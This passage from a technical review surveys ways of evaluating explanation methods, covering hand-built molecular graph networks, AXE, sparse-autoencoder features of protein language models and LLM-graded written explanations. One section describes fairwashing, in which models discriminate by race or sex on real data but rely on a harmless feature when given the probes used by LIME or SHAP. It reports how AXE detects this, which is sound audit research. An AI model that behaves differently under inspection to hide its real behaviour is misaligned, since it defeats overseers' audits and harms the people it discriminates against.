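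This happened with Pattern 4, which includes a nitrogen atom with two identical carbon chains. The network has one circuit for nitrogens with three carbon neighbours and another for nitrogens with four. In one molecule the nitrogen had four, including a methyl group outside the pattern. Deleting the methyl group does not change the answer, because the three-carbon circuit takes over. In the faded versions, the four-carbon count stays at zero until α, the strength of the input, reaches about 0.91. Above that, the count is 4α³ − 3 and depends on all four carbons. Integrated Gradients included this temporary influence and ranked the methyl carbon above two atoms of the pattern. It ranked atoms imperfectly in about 15 per cent of the molecules with Pattern 4.

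Matuszek and colleagues then built a network to make the effect worse. It detects Pattern 12 in six layers instead of one. They added a feature that carries almost no information because it is active for any atom with a neighbour, which is nearly every atom. Four of the layers only pass the useful features along, but their messages also involve this uninformative feature. Atoms outside the pattern now have some influence on the faded versions, although the pattern alone still decides the answer. Integrated Gradients had ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules with the ordinary Pattern 12 network, but did so in only 7.6 per cent with the new one. The average AUROC was still 0.97, so a high average does not show that most molecules were ranked perfectly.

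Whether Integrated Gradients is wrong here depends on what it means for a network to use an atom. The network's calculation passes through the extra atoms, but its answer does not depend on them. Matuszek and colleagues count an atom as used only if the answer depends on it. That suits a chemist who wants to know why a molecule was flagged, but an engineer looking for wasted computation might prefer the explanation that includes the extra atoms.

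### What hand-built networks leave out

Matuszek and colleagues warn against using WOMBAT as a ranking. It can prove that a failure is possible and show its cause, but it can't show how common the failure is in trained networks. It also leaves out rings, because standard GNNs cannot, in general, detect specific rings. That excludes much of the chemistry that evaluators care about, including the aromatic nitro compounds in MUTAG.

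To test whether the results held for a more conventional design, they hand-built another network that detects molecules with both a fluorine atom and a carbon–oxygen double bond. Every explainer did poorly. Saliency had the best average AUROC, 0.79, and was the only method to produce any perfect explanations, in 3 of 9,999 molecules.

This error comes partly from the explainer and partly from the network's design. The builders represented oxygen by a row of zeros, which is also how a blanked-out atom appears to this network, so an explainer that compares an atom with a blank cannot detect that the oxygen matters. A trained network would be unlikely to represent an element by exact zeros.

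The results on molecules without the pattern differ even more. In the main WOMBAT networks, Integrated Gradients passed on every such molecule, compared with 39 per cent in B-XAIC. A hand-built network can be completely insensitive to a molecule that lacks its pattern, but a trained one rarely is, and Proszewska and colleagues say that its output remains unevenly sensitive to different atoms. If so, an explainer that reports uneven weights may be describing the network correctly. Results from the conventional hand-built network support this reading. Integrated Gradients passed on only 15 per cent of its negative molecules, and Matuszek and colleagues point out that a molecule with just one of the two required parts does raise the output.

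Researchers can also keep a trained network and derive the reference from its behaviour. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the label from those that influence the model, and build references for the latter. They use artificial images, tables and time series from which they can remove a part cleanly. A part's importance is the model's output with it minus the output without it, so if the model relies on a shortcut, the reference lists the shortcut as important.

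This works less well when one part can substitute for another. If a molecule has two chlorine atoms and the task is to detect halogens, removing either one doesn't change the answer, so both would get an importance of zero. The definition also resembles the way many explainers calculate importance, which could give those explainers an advantage.

### The case against ideal explanations

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving up reference explanations altogether. Its most important argument starts from the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call such a group of models a Rashomon set. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) develops the argument further.

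Suppose the hospital has two equally accurate models, one that relies on the ward and one that relies on the clinical readings. If the reference is "temperature and heart rate" for both, an explainer that correctly reports the ward for the first model will score worse than one that reports temperature and heart rate for both. Yet the hospital needs to know this difference to choose between the models, since their accuracy is the same. A fixed reference therefore rewards explainers for ignoring the model. The same problem arises with images, where evaluators often mark an explanation as correct for highlighting the object, whether or not the model used it.

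Rawal and colleagues also object to common scores for simple models. When the reference is the weights of a model that adds two weighted inputs, a score that compares only the order of the features treats weights of 0.7 and 0.3 the same as 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.99 and 0.98. They call this absurd, but the problem lies more with coarse scores than with references, because a score that compared the sizes of the weights would distinguish these cases.

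Rawal and colleagues propose instead that an explanation's score should depend on the case and on the model, but not on how the model treats unrealistic inputs. The last requirement rules out many faithfulness tests, because those tests alter inputs. LIME and SHAP also work by altering inputs, so Rawal and colleagues argue that the tests favour the methods they are supposed to evaluate.

Their alternative, AXE, rests on the idea that a good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do. For each case, it works as follows:

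1. Take the few features to which the explanation gives the most weight.
2. Find the cases in the data that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for this case from its outputs for those neighbours.
4. Check the prediction against the model's actual output.

The score is the share of cases predicted correctly. Suppose the hospital model relies only on the ward. For a patient in ward 7, the explanation "ward 7" selects other patients in that ward. The model flagged all of them, so the prediction is right. The explanation "temperature" selects patients with similar temperatures from across the hospital, and the model's outputs for them don't reliably predict its output for this patient.

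### Catching explanations that hide a protected attribute

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on fairwashing, a known form of deception. The models in the test base their predictions on race or sex when they receive realistic data, but on a harmless feature when they receive the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. The explainer therefore reports the harmless feature, which hides the discrimination.

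The researchers ran ten tests on three datasets about credit and crime. In each, they wrote competing explanations by hand, some honestly naming the protected attribute and others naming a harmless decoy. AXE scored the honest explanations higher in all ten tests, giving them between 0.955 and 1.000 and the decoys between 0.680 and 0.765. Two other methods score explanations by altering inputs. The method that alters the features an explanation calls important failed in three of the ten tests, and the one that alters the unimportant features failed in seven.

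AXE succeeded because it uses only real cases, on which the deceptive models behave as they would in use. But the conditions were easy, since each model relied on a single feature and each explanation named only one. A decoy that correlates closely with the protected attribute would be much harder to detect. If nearly everyone in a neighbourhood is the same race, an explanation that names the neighbourhood will predict the model's output almost as well as one that names race.

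The same weakness limits how well AXE handles equally accurate models. AXE uses only a model's outputs on the data. If the patients in ward 7 are exactly those who meet the protocol, the ward model and the protocol model give the same output for every patient, so AXE must give any explanation the same score for both. Rawal and colleagues say that AXE distinguishes models in a Rashomon set that make *different* predictions, but like a fixed reference, it cannot distinguish models that reach the same predictions in different ways.

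AXE in its current form can't replace the chemical benchmarks either. It needs a table in which each column means the same thing for every case, but the seventh atom of one molecule doesn't correspond to the seventh atom of another.

### Whether a learned rule is a fair test

In their defense, the benchmarks do not apply a reference to just any accurate model. Proszewska and colleagues describe B-XAIC as a unit test, since there is little point in trying explainers on harder problems if they cannot recover a simple rule that a network has demonstrably learned. WOMBAT goes further, because its reference comes from the network itself and changes from molecule to molecule. The argument from equally accurate models therefore does not apply to WOMBAT, but nobody would use its networks to predict anything else.

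For B-XAIC, the reply is only as strong as the evidence that the network learned the rule. Models that are equally accurate on ordinary data may differ on cases chosen to separate them. A network that recognised boron by its usual surroundings would have failed on the random molecules, but this one passed. The reference therefore seems fair for boron, phosphorus and halogens. For indole, it is fair to expect explainers to highlight the nitrogen, but perhaps not all nine atoms. For PAINS and large rings, the evidence does not support blaming the explainers.

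Ring counting may be the least fair task of all, although its macro-F1 of 99.5 per cent makes it look like one of the safest. In a connected molecule, the number of rings equals the number of bonds minus the number of atoms, plus one. Naphthalene, leaving out its hydrogens, has 11 bonds and 10 atoms, so it has two rings. A network can use this formula without finding a single ring. For each atom, it halves the number of bonds and subtracts one, then it sums the results and adds one. In naphthalene, the eight atoms with two bonds contribute nothing to the sum, and the two atoms shared by both rings contribute a half each. A faithful attribution might therefore highlight only those two atoms, while the reference marks all ten.

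The results fit this possibility. GIN, which adds up messages and so can count bonds, did far better at ring counting than the two networks that average or rescale messages, which reached macro-F1 scores of 83 and 80 per cent. GIN did badly on large rings, where the formula doesn't help. Explainers also did worst on the ring tasks. These results don't prove that GIN used the formula, but no set of test molecules could rule it out, because the formula gives the right answer for every molecule, so an evaluator would have to look inside the network.

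## Curated databases as the reference for features inside a model

Nobody can tell from a network's answers that it counts rings by formula, so an evaluator has to examine the unlabeled numbers it computes along the way. Protein research is a good field in which to try labeling such numbers, because biologists have already recorded what particular stretches of many proteins do. These records give the evaluator a catalogue of things that a feature inside the model might stand for, whereas the reference in the chemical benchmarks listed the atoms that should matter for one prediction.

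### Protein language models and sparse autoencoders

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape. A protein language model treats the chain as text, with one letter per amino acid. Its trainers hide about 15 per cent of the letters, and the model learns to guess them from the rest. During this training, it gets no information about the protein's shape or function. The smallest version of ESM-2, a widely used family of these models, has six layers, and each layer represents each amino acid as 320 numbers.

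A single one of these numbers, called a neuron, rarely has one clear meaning. The usual explanation is superposition: the model keeps track of more patterns than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several patterns. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the 320 numbers as a much longer list, say 10,240 features, and then reconstructs the original numbers from that list:

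x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … 

Here x is the set of 320 numbers for one amino acid, fᵢ is how active feature i is for that amino acid, dᵢ is the fixed pattern that the feature contributes, and b is a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the f's, which pushes most of them to zero. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) reports that its features were active on about 1 per cent of the amino acids in a protein.

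This procedure makes no reference to biology. The researcher Gujral told MIT News that training rewards sparsity rather than interpretability, and that interpretability turns out to follow. A database that wasn't used in training can therefore serve as an independent check. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) instead trains some of the features to predict database annotations and to follow logical relations between concepts. Those features match the concepts more closely, but the match is weaker evidence about the original model because the autoencoder was trained to produce it.

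### Matching features to Swiss-Prot

Swiss-Prot is the part of the UniProt protein database that experts curate by hand, using experiments and published research. Its entries mark features of a protein such as binding sites, short motifs and domains (distinct structural or functional units). Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, a preprint that later appeared in *Nature Methods*, used these entries to name features from the smallest ESM-2 model. Their procedure had five steps:

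1. Sample 50,000 proteins, split them into two halves, and keep the concepts that are common enough in the first half. This left 433.
2. Rescale each feature so that its highest activation is 1.
3. Choose a threshold from 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and count the feature as "on" wherever it exceeds the threshold.
4. Compare the "on" positions with the annotated ones, compute F1, and keep the threshold that gives the highest value.
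5. Take every pair of a feature and a concept with an F1 above 0.5 and test it on the other half of the proteins. The pair counts as a match only if it exceeds 0.5 again.

The last step is necessary because each layer has about 4.4 million possible pairs and each pair gets five chances, so some will score well by luck. Testing on new proteins is less effective against similarity between related proteins, since random halves of a database can contain close relatives of the same protein. Setlur and colleagues reduced this problem in their own sample by grouping similar sequences and taking at most one protein from each group.

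### A recall of 0.011

One of Simon and Zou's features is active at two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain. It had perfect precision in the 45 test examples, but its recall was only 0.011 because Swiss-Prot marks the whole domain. That recall implies an average domain length of about 180 amino acids.

Simon and Zou therefore redefined recall as the share of annotated regions in which the feature is on at least once, while precision still counts amino acids. The recombinase feature is on at least once in every annotated region, so its recall rises to 1.0. The table compares it with three invented features for the same domain.

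| Feature is on at | Precision | Recall per amino acid | F1 | Recall per region | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two positions in every domain (the real feature) | 1.00 | 0.011 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every position in every domain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every position in half of the domains | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Two positions in every domain, and twice as many elsewhere | 0.33 | 0.011 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

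The change corrects a mismatch. Curators mark a domain to record where it begins and ends, but some amino acids within it are more distinctive than others. It therefore makes little sense to penalise a feature for picking out the two that never vary.

However, the new score no longer distinguishes a feature that covers a whole domain from one that activates on only part of it. It also makes the pass mark of 0.5 quite low, because a feature with perfect recall per region needs a precision of just over one third, so most of its activity can lie outside the concept it is named after. Something similar happened with three features that matched the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, a group of bacterial membrane proteins. Their F1 scores were 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Simon and Zou found that only the first was specific to these receptors, while the other two responded to barrels in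 general. If the lowest-scoring feature had perfect recall, its precision was only 0.44.

Long regions are also easy to hit by accident, so whether a feature passes for them depends almost entirely on its precision. A feature that was on at a random 1 per cent of positions would touch about 84 per cent of regions 180 amino acids long. It would still fail for nearly all concepts, because its precision would be no higher than the share of amino acids that the concept covers.

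*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) used the same score on a much larger ESM-2 model. One of its autoencoders matched 195 of 256 domains but only 5 of 37 motifs. The scoring may explain part of that difference because motifs are short, but the model may also represent domains better.

The adjusted score reasonably tests whether a feature is specific to one kind of region, but it does not justify naming the feature after the whole region. "Two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases" would be a better name than "tyrosine recombinase domain". Reporting both kinds of recall would show readers the difference.

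### Counting the matches

Simon and Zou matched 2,548 features to Swiss-Prot concepts in the best layer, compared with at most 46 neurons. They take the difference as strong evidence for superposition. A 2026 review, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives 2,309 features instead of 2,548, so the preprint's figure may not be final.

The raw counts of 2,548 for features and 46 for neurons exaggerate the gap, because there are 32 times as many features as neurons. As shares, they are about 25 per cent of 10,240 features and 14 per cent of 320 neurons. Simon and Zou say that database concepts label fewer than 20 per cent of the features. The 25 per cent may be higher because their method counts pairs of features and concepts, so a feature that matches two concepts may count twice. The recall adjustment can also inflate the total, because many features can each match a different part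 of one long domain and still get a perfect score.

The number of distinct concepts is a better measure, since extra features for the same domain do not increase it. The features still lead the neurons on this measure, by 143 to 15. The comparison is slightly unfair to neurons because Simon and Zou count a neuron as on only when its value is high, so they would miss one that marks a concept with an unusually low value.

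Their control experiment is more convincing. They shuffled the weights within each part of ESM-2, trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model, and repeated the matching. No feature matched any of the biological concepts, so the original matches depend on what the model learned, not only on the autoencoder or the protein sequences. Hundreds of features from the shuffled model still corresponded to single types of amino acid, so a feature that detects cysteine, for example, is no evidence of learning, because the identity of the amino acid is already in the input.

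The number of matched concepts also depends on the size of the model. Parsan and colleagues matched 233 of 476 concepts with the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2. With the 8-million-parameter version, which Simon and Zou used, they matched only 72 or 95, depending on the type of autoencoder. A low count can therefore come from the model, the autoencoder or the database.

### Features without a label

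More than 80% of Simon and Zou's features have no database label. An unlabeled feature may be noise, a real pattern that nobody has recorded, or a pattern too specific for the available concepts.

To find out whether unlabelled features had any consistent meaning, Simon and Zou gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins on which a feature was more or less active and asked it to describe the feature. Claude then used the description to predict the feature's highest activation in other proteins. Across about 1,200 features, the median correlation between the predicted and actual values was 0.72, and the correlation hardly depended on how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot. One of the features with a usable description detects a kind of helix that Swiss-Prot does not annotate.

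Many unlabelled features are evidently not noise. But Simon and Zou left out of the test any feature for which they could not find 20 strongly activating proteins, and those rare features seem the most likely to be noise. They also tested predictions only of how active a feature would be in a protein, not of where in the protein it would be active.

A description is little evidence of what a feature represents, because a language model can write one for anything. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, used an autoencoder whose 16,384 features all have descriptions by GPT-5. From the 64 most active features in each protein, they identified the correct enzyme class out of 161 in 78.9 per cent of cases, compared with 57.3 per cent using short runs of amino acids. This shows that the features carry information about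 enzymes, but it doesn't test the descriptions, since the predictions would be the same if every description were wrong.

Setlur and colleagues tried to replace descriptions with measurements. For each amino acid, they computed 44 properties of its surroundings, mostly about how the chain bends, twists and touches itself, and trained a classifier to predict from these properties where a feature would be active. In layer 4 of the small ESM-2 model, geometry was significantly related to 92.8 per cent of the features, compared with 61.5 per cent for position-by-position labels from InterPro, a database that combines several others.

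Most of those relationships were weak. On new proteins, 82 per cent of the features with a geometric annotation had an area under the precision-recall curve below 0.3, and only 6 per cent exceeded 0.6. A random classifier would score about 0.01, so even the weak relationships beat chance, but they hardly explain what the features represent. The significance test was easy to pass because a relationship only had to beat randomly shuffled positions. Simple facts about location in the chain passed it for 79 per cent of features.

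Geometry is more useful for showing where database concepts are too coarse. It could distinguish about 78 per cent of the layer 4 features that shared an InterPro label. In one protein, four features labelled "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain" were active on different parts of the domain, and three of them picked out different stretches of helix. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge some risk of circularity, because the shapes came from AlphaFold, another predictive model, and not from experiments. They checked a small subset against experimental structures.

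A concept can also lack a matching feature because the autoencoder has divided it among several. Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, studied a model that predicts protein structures. The best single feature for strands, the stretches that line up to form sheets, had an F1 of 0.51, while a simple classifier trained on the model's original activations reached 0.82. Anyone who looked only for a matching feature would have underestimated what the model represents.

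### When the database is missing a label

If a feature is active where Swiss-Prot has no annotation, the score counts a false positive, but the database may be at fault. Simon and Zou examined three such cases:

- One feature marks a conserved position in the Nudix box, a short motif. Every protein that strongly activated it had the Nudix label except one. The InterPro entry for that protein mentions the motif.
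- Another feature covers about 80 amino acids of the peptidase S1 domain. It was active in a protein without that label, and InterPro again lists the domain.
- A feature found in enzymes that transfer sugars was active next to binding sites annotated in one protein. Simon and Zou proposed the corresponding sites in similar proteins that had no such annotations. They did not validate these proposals.

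InterPro confirms only that the motif or domain occurs somewhere in the protein, not that it lies where the feature was active. And if InterPro can confirm it, the knowledge already existed. Reviewers of the preprint on PREreview asked why the Nudix protein had no label, and whether a standard search for similar sequences or TrEMBL, where UniProt keeps automatic annotations, would have supplied one. The feature would be much more valuable for proteins that neither can label.

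Simon and Zou say that false positives "often" indicate missing annotations, but a few chosen examples cannot establish how often. Jedryszek and colleagues measured this for helices and strands, where a program can label every amino acid from the protein's structure. They used AlphaFold structures for 99 proteins. Their helix classifier had an F1 of 0.85 against these complete labels but only 0.41 against Swiss-Prot. The program labelled 90 per cent of the apparent false positives as helices, compared with 36 per cent of unannotated amino acids in general. For strands the figures were 61 and 10 per cent, so many of those false positives may have been real mistakes.

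Few concepts allow such a check. No program can list every binding site from a structure with the same confidence, which is why curators are needed.

Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, faced this problem with a chat model they had trained to predict protein structures and answer questions about what proteins do. The model takes its input from ESM-C, an existing protein model. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on that input and on the folding memory, the internal record of a protein that the model uses when it answers. They labeled a feature only if it predicted a Swiss-Prot concept on new proteins better than an untrained autoencoder could. The last three columns show how many concepts have their own feature.

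| Autoencoder trained on | Features with a label | Domains and motifs, of 179 | Binding sites, of 141 | Active sites, of 69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-C input | 21.3% | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| Folding memory before training on function | 13.6% | 50 | 32 | 13 |
| Folding memory after training on function | 13.7% | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| Nothing (untrained) | 1.1% | – | – | – |

The ESM-C input has the largest share of labelled features but the worst coverage in every category. Most of its labelled features detect whole protein families, whereas the folding memory has more features for functional sites. Ranking models by their share of labelled features would have hidden these differences.

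A published label score could be too high or too low. Lu and colleagues call their scores lower bounds because a missing annotation counts as a negative. That is right for missing annotations, but picking the best of thousands of features raises scores, and Jedryszek and colleagues warn that this can be a particular problem for rare concepts.

Features can also suggest things that no database contains. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025), Adams and colleagues treat predictive features with no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026) tested such hypotheses on nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some features that their model associated with heat resistance marked known stabilising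 parts, and others marked amino acids that nobody had described as stabilising. They simulated the physics of selected mutations, and the results made these candidates more plausible. Simulations don't replace experiments, but they can test proposals that no database covers.

### Whether the model uses a feature

A match with Swiss-Prot is a correlation between where a feature is active and what curators wrote. It does not show that the model uses the feature to make predictions. To test that, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes.

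Jedryszek and colleagues looked for directions in their model's internal numbers that indicate helices, strands and coils (the irregular stretches in between), and then added each direction to the numbers for new proteins. The helix direction raised the share of helix in the predicted structure by 3.9 percentage points, and the coil direction raised the share of coil by 6.1. The strand direction identified strands with a precision of 0.93, but adding it did not increase their share at any of the 13 layers tested. They suspect that the model stores strand pairing in a separate set of numbers about pairs of amino acids, which they had not edited. If so, the model may well use information about strands, but not through this direction.

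Simon and Zou intervened on a simpler pattern, the glycine at every third position in collagen. They took a short sequence with a glycine and a hidden position three places later, and increased three features that are active on such repeats, but only at the visible glycine. The model then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position as well. Features that matched glycine almost perfectly, two of them with an F1 of 0.99 or more, affected only the position where Simon and Zou changed them. In the few similar sequences they tested, how closely a feature matched glycine did little to predict how far its influence reached.

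Adding a direction inside a model and removing it can also give different answers about its role. Lu and colleagues edited directions associated with particular functions, though not their labelled features. When they added the direction for RNA binding, RumiFold attributed that function to 76 per cent of proteins that lack it. The figure was 46 per cent for calcium binding and only 9 per cent for ATP binding, the weakest of the five functions they tried. When they removed a function's direction from proteins that have the function, RumiFold still assigned it to 88 per cent of them, presumably because the model stores the same information in several places.

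Setlur and colleagues came closest to testing annotated features on a larger scale. They switched off 200 features, one at a time, across 947 proteins and measured how the model's predicted contacts between amino acids changed. For a significant proportion of the features, the geometric property linked to the feature changed more in the predicted contacts than it did when they switched off control features that were active about as often. They call the experiment preliminary, and the small ESM-2 model they used predicts only contacts, not full structures. The control is still worth copying, because switching off almost any active feature will change something.

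## Written explanations scored against lists of expert criteria

A Swiss-Prot entry gives the exact position of a binding site, but much expert knowledge is less precise. For example, cosmologists know that large empty regions in a map of matter are informative, but nobody has outlined all of them in advance. The FIX benchmark applies criteria based on such knowledge to parts of an input, and T-FIX applies them to explanations that language models write.

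### Groups of features in FIX

Jin and colleagues built FIX because a single pixel or word rarely means anything to an expert. FIX scores groups of features, such as all the pixels of one organ. A function called ExpertAlign, designed with experts for each task, gives every group a value from 0 to 1. The score for a whole set of groups then takes two averages:

FeatureAlign(i) = average ExpertAlign of the groups that contain feature i, or 0 if no group contains it

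FIXScore = average FeatureAlign over all features

Suppose an image has ten pixels. One group covers pixels 1 to 4 and has an ExpertAlign of 1, and another covers pixels 4 to 6 and has 0.5. Pixels 1 to 3 get 1 each, pixel 4 is in both groups and gets their average, 0.75, pixels 5 and 6 get 0.5 each, and the other four get 0. The FIXScore is the average over all ten pixels, 4.75/10 or 0.475, so leaving pixels out of the groups lowers it.

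When experts have outlined the relevant structures, as surgeons did for images of gallbladder operations, ExpertAlign is the group's best intersection over union with any outlined structure. When there are no outlines, ExpertAlign is a formula. In maps of matter in the universe, cosmologists look for voids, which are large sparse regions, and clusters, which are dense spots:

ExpertAlign = purity × share of the group's pixels that lie in a void or a cluster

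Purity is 1 if those pixels are all void or all cluster, and it falls as the two mix. A group of ten pixels with six in voids, none in clusters and four in neither scores 1 × 0.6 = 0.6.

Jin and colleagues conclude that existing ways of grouping features match expert knowledge poorly. Their baselines suggest that some of the scores are also poor measures of how good a grouping is. On the gallbladder images, a single group containing the entire image scored 0.46, while the best real method scored 0.36. The entire image does well because it covers every pixel, so its overlap with the largest structure equals that structure's share of the image. On the maps of matter, random groups scored 0.551, and all but one of the other methods scored between 0.548 and 0.559. The score was more informative for astronomical time series, where clustering scored 0.26 and random groups scored 0.04.

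### Drafting the criteria for T-FIX

Havaldar and colleagues, many of whom also worked on FIX, wrote lists of criteria for seven tasks, each with about 100 test cases.

| Task | Criteria | Example of a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate two properties of the universe from a map of matter | 6 | Large, frequent voids indicate less matter |
| Classify an astronomical object from its changing brightness | 7 | How fast it brightens and fades |
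| Rate the politeness of a message | 19 | Words such as "please" |
| Name the emotion in an online comment | 18 | Apologies and self-blame indicate remorse |
| Find safe and unsafe regions in gallbladder surgery | 9 | Only two structures enter the gallbladder |
| Predict cardiac arrest from a heart trace | 10 | A sudden fall in heart rate of 30 per cent or more |
| Predict sepsis within 12 hours | 9 | Blood lactate of 2 mmol/L or more |

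For each task, OpenAI's o3 model searched the literature and drafted a list of criteria with citations. Over at least two rounds, one specialist per task then removed wrong criteria, added missing ones and checked that colleagues would accept the list. Havaldar and colleagues started from a literature search to avoid depending on one person's views, though they concede that several experts per task would have been better.

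Starting from a draft also carries a risk, because people tend to accept what they are shown. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label the themes of conversations, some with suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions largely adopted them, and the model's measured performance rose when the researchers scored it against the resulting labels. Specialists may resist suggestions better than crowdworkers, but the experiment did not test this. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), specialists accepted 64 per cent of the fields in AI-drafted education plans without changes. The paper warns that the resulting reference may favour systems that write like the drafting model.

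Missing criteria are probably harder to catch than wrong ones, because a reviewer has to think of them without seeing them on the list. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had language models use a checklist to choose the better of two answers. The models were 27 percentage points less accurate with checklists they had written themselves than with checklists written by human annotators. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' checklists leaving out requirements that an instruction only implies, such as rest stops on a walking tour for elderly people. The gap may well be smaller for T-FIX, whose criteria are more general and come from published research.

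Drafting more criteria in the same way may not help much. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) separates criteria that a model never generated from those it generated but ranked too low to keep, and finds that varying the search strategy adds much more coverage than generating more candidates. A simple check for T-FIX would be to have a second specialist write a list of criteria for one task without seeing the draft.

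### From an explanation to a score

The revised version of T-FIX, from 2026, uses the language model GPT-5 mini to score an explanation in five steps:

1. Split the explanation into claims that each express one idea and make sense on their own.
2. Filter out claims that the input does not support or that do not help to explain the prediction. They stay in the count and score 0.
3. For each criterion, collect the remaining claims that relate to it. A claim can belong to several groups.
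4. Grade each group against its criterion as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).
5. Give each claim the best grade of any group it belongs to, and average over all the claims.

The first version, from November 2025, graded each claim alone instead of grouping related claims. Experts objected that some criteria need several facts at once. For example, the sepsis criterion SIRS requires two of four signs: an abnormal temperature, pulse, breathing rate or white-cell count. A claim about fever alone can match it only partly. The team also dropped an early scale with steps of 0.1, because it was unclear how a 0.4 differed from a 0.6 and the grades changed from run to run.

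Here is an invented explanation for a patient whom a model considers at risk of sepsis:

| Claim | Assessment | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Her temperature is 38.6 °C | Meets SIRS together with the next claim | 1 |
| Her heart rate is 104 | Meets SIRS together with the previous claim | 1 |
| She is elderly | Partial, because the criterion is an age of 65 or over and the claim gives no age | 0.5 |
| She probably has a urinary infection | Nothing in her record supports this | 0 |
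| Her platelet count is high | True, but irrelevant, because only a low count is a criterion | 0 |

The score is 2.5/5 = 0.5. If the explanation had made only the claim "her lactate is 4 mmol/L", it would have scored 1.0. Deleting the last three claims from the table would also raise the score to 1.0.

The T-FIX score is a kind of precision. It divides by the number of claims in the explanation, whereas FIX divides by the size of the input, so T-FIX does not reward completeness. Havaldar and colleagues point out that most good explanations cite only three to five criteria, which is a fair reason not to require all nine. But an evaluator could still count how many of the criteria that the particular patient meets appear in the explanation.

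They did measure breadth across whole datasets. In the first version, GPT-4o's explanations tended to keep returning to the same few criteria on the tasks where it did badly. The lists contain between 6 and 19 criteria, though, and a longer list leaves more room for variety, so comparing tasks requires adjusting for list length.

Grouping solved the SIRS problem, but it can give a vague claim credit for the precise claims grouped with it. If the explanation above also contained "she feels hot", that claim could join the SIRS group and get a full point because of the two exact readings. This may be common, since the team told the model to group generously.

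Explanations of negative predictions are hard to score because they have to cite normal or missing findings. Havaldar and colleagues would give full marks to the claim that a patient is not at risk because she is 37. But in one of their examples, they give no marks to the claim that dense adhesions hide the cystic plate, a surface that surgeons try to expose, because the claim states the opposite of the criterion. A surgeon might consider the claim an excellent reason to call the region unsafe, and another criterion on the same list concerns dense scarring.

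None of the five steps examines the model that made the prediction. Step 2 checks claims against the patient's record, not against what the model used. The program that prints the protocol would therefore also score well. The grading is also not deterministic, whereas in *RGDT-Bench* a conventional program made the comparison with policy rules.

### Checking the grader

Six annotators checked the scoring on 35 explanations, five per task, with two annotators for each. They gave every output 1 for accurate, 0.5 for partly accurate and 0 for wrong.

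| Step | Items | Average accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting into claims | 35 explanations | 0.943 | 0.717 |
| Filtering and grouping | 295 claims | 0.871 | 0.402 |
| Grading against criteria | 211 claims | 0.923 | 0.405 |

The annotators were the researchers themselves, doctoral students in machine learning whom the specialists had briefed. Agreement was lowest for sepsis, with a kappa of 0.35. As with the engineers in *DiagnosticIQ*, a low kappa is possible even when most ratings are favourable.

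These figures may not describe the current procedure. They are identical to the third decimal place in both versions of the paper, although Havaldar and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 mini and added the grouping step between the two versions. The revised paper appears to have reused the old results under a new label.

The team also asked each specialist to discuss 10 to 20 graded claims. The specialists mostly agreed with the grades, especially for claims about plain facts, such as a light curve that rises quickly to a peak. They agreed less with the grades for claims that required interpretation. The grader gave full marks to the claim that fading at all wavelengths supports a particular type of supernova, but the astrophysicist would have given half, since many short-lived objects fade that way. The surgeon noticed that some explanations for gallbladder surgery described tissue that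 was not in the image. The cardiologist found a claim that treated 30 as an "advanced age".

*Rubricon* (2026) gives some independent support for using GPT-5 mini as a grader. It compared four models with human experts on more than 3,400 response-criterion pairs, and GPT-5 mini agreed with the experts most closely. Its verdicts matched on 97.2 per cent of criteria across eight runs. The experts had written the criteria themselves, so the result supports the model's grading but does not test AI-drafted lists.

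Language models are still far from interchangeable with experts, or with one another, when grading single criteria. In *LexRubric* (2026), a Qwen model agreed with legal experts on 79 per cent of items, with a kappa of 0.59. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.53 between graders from Anthropic and Google. Their kappa was 0.65 on output from the clearly weakest of three research systems and 0.40 on output from the best. If that pattern holds generally, grading will become less reliable as explanations improve.

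### Six models on seven tasks

Havaldar and colleagues scored explanations from six models. Scores were higher in cosmology and psychology than in most of the medical tasks. The next table gives results for one task from each field, using plain prompts and GPT-5 mini as the grader. For the maps of matter, performance is the squared error, so lower is better. For emotions it is the share of correct answers, and for surgery, the overlap with the regions that surgeons marked.

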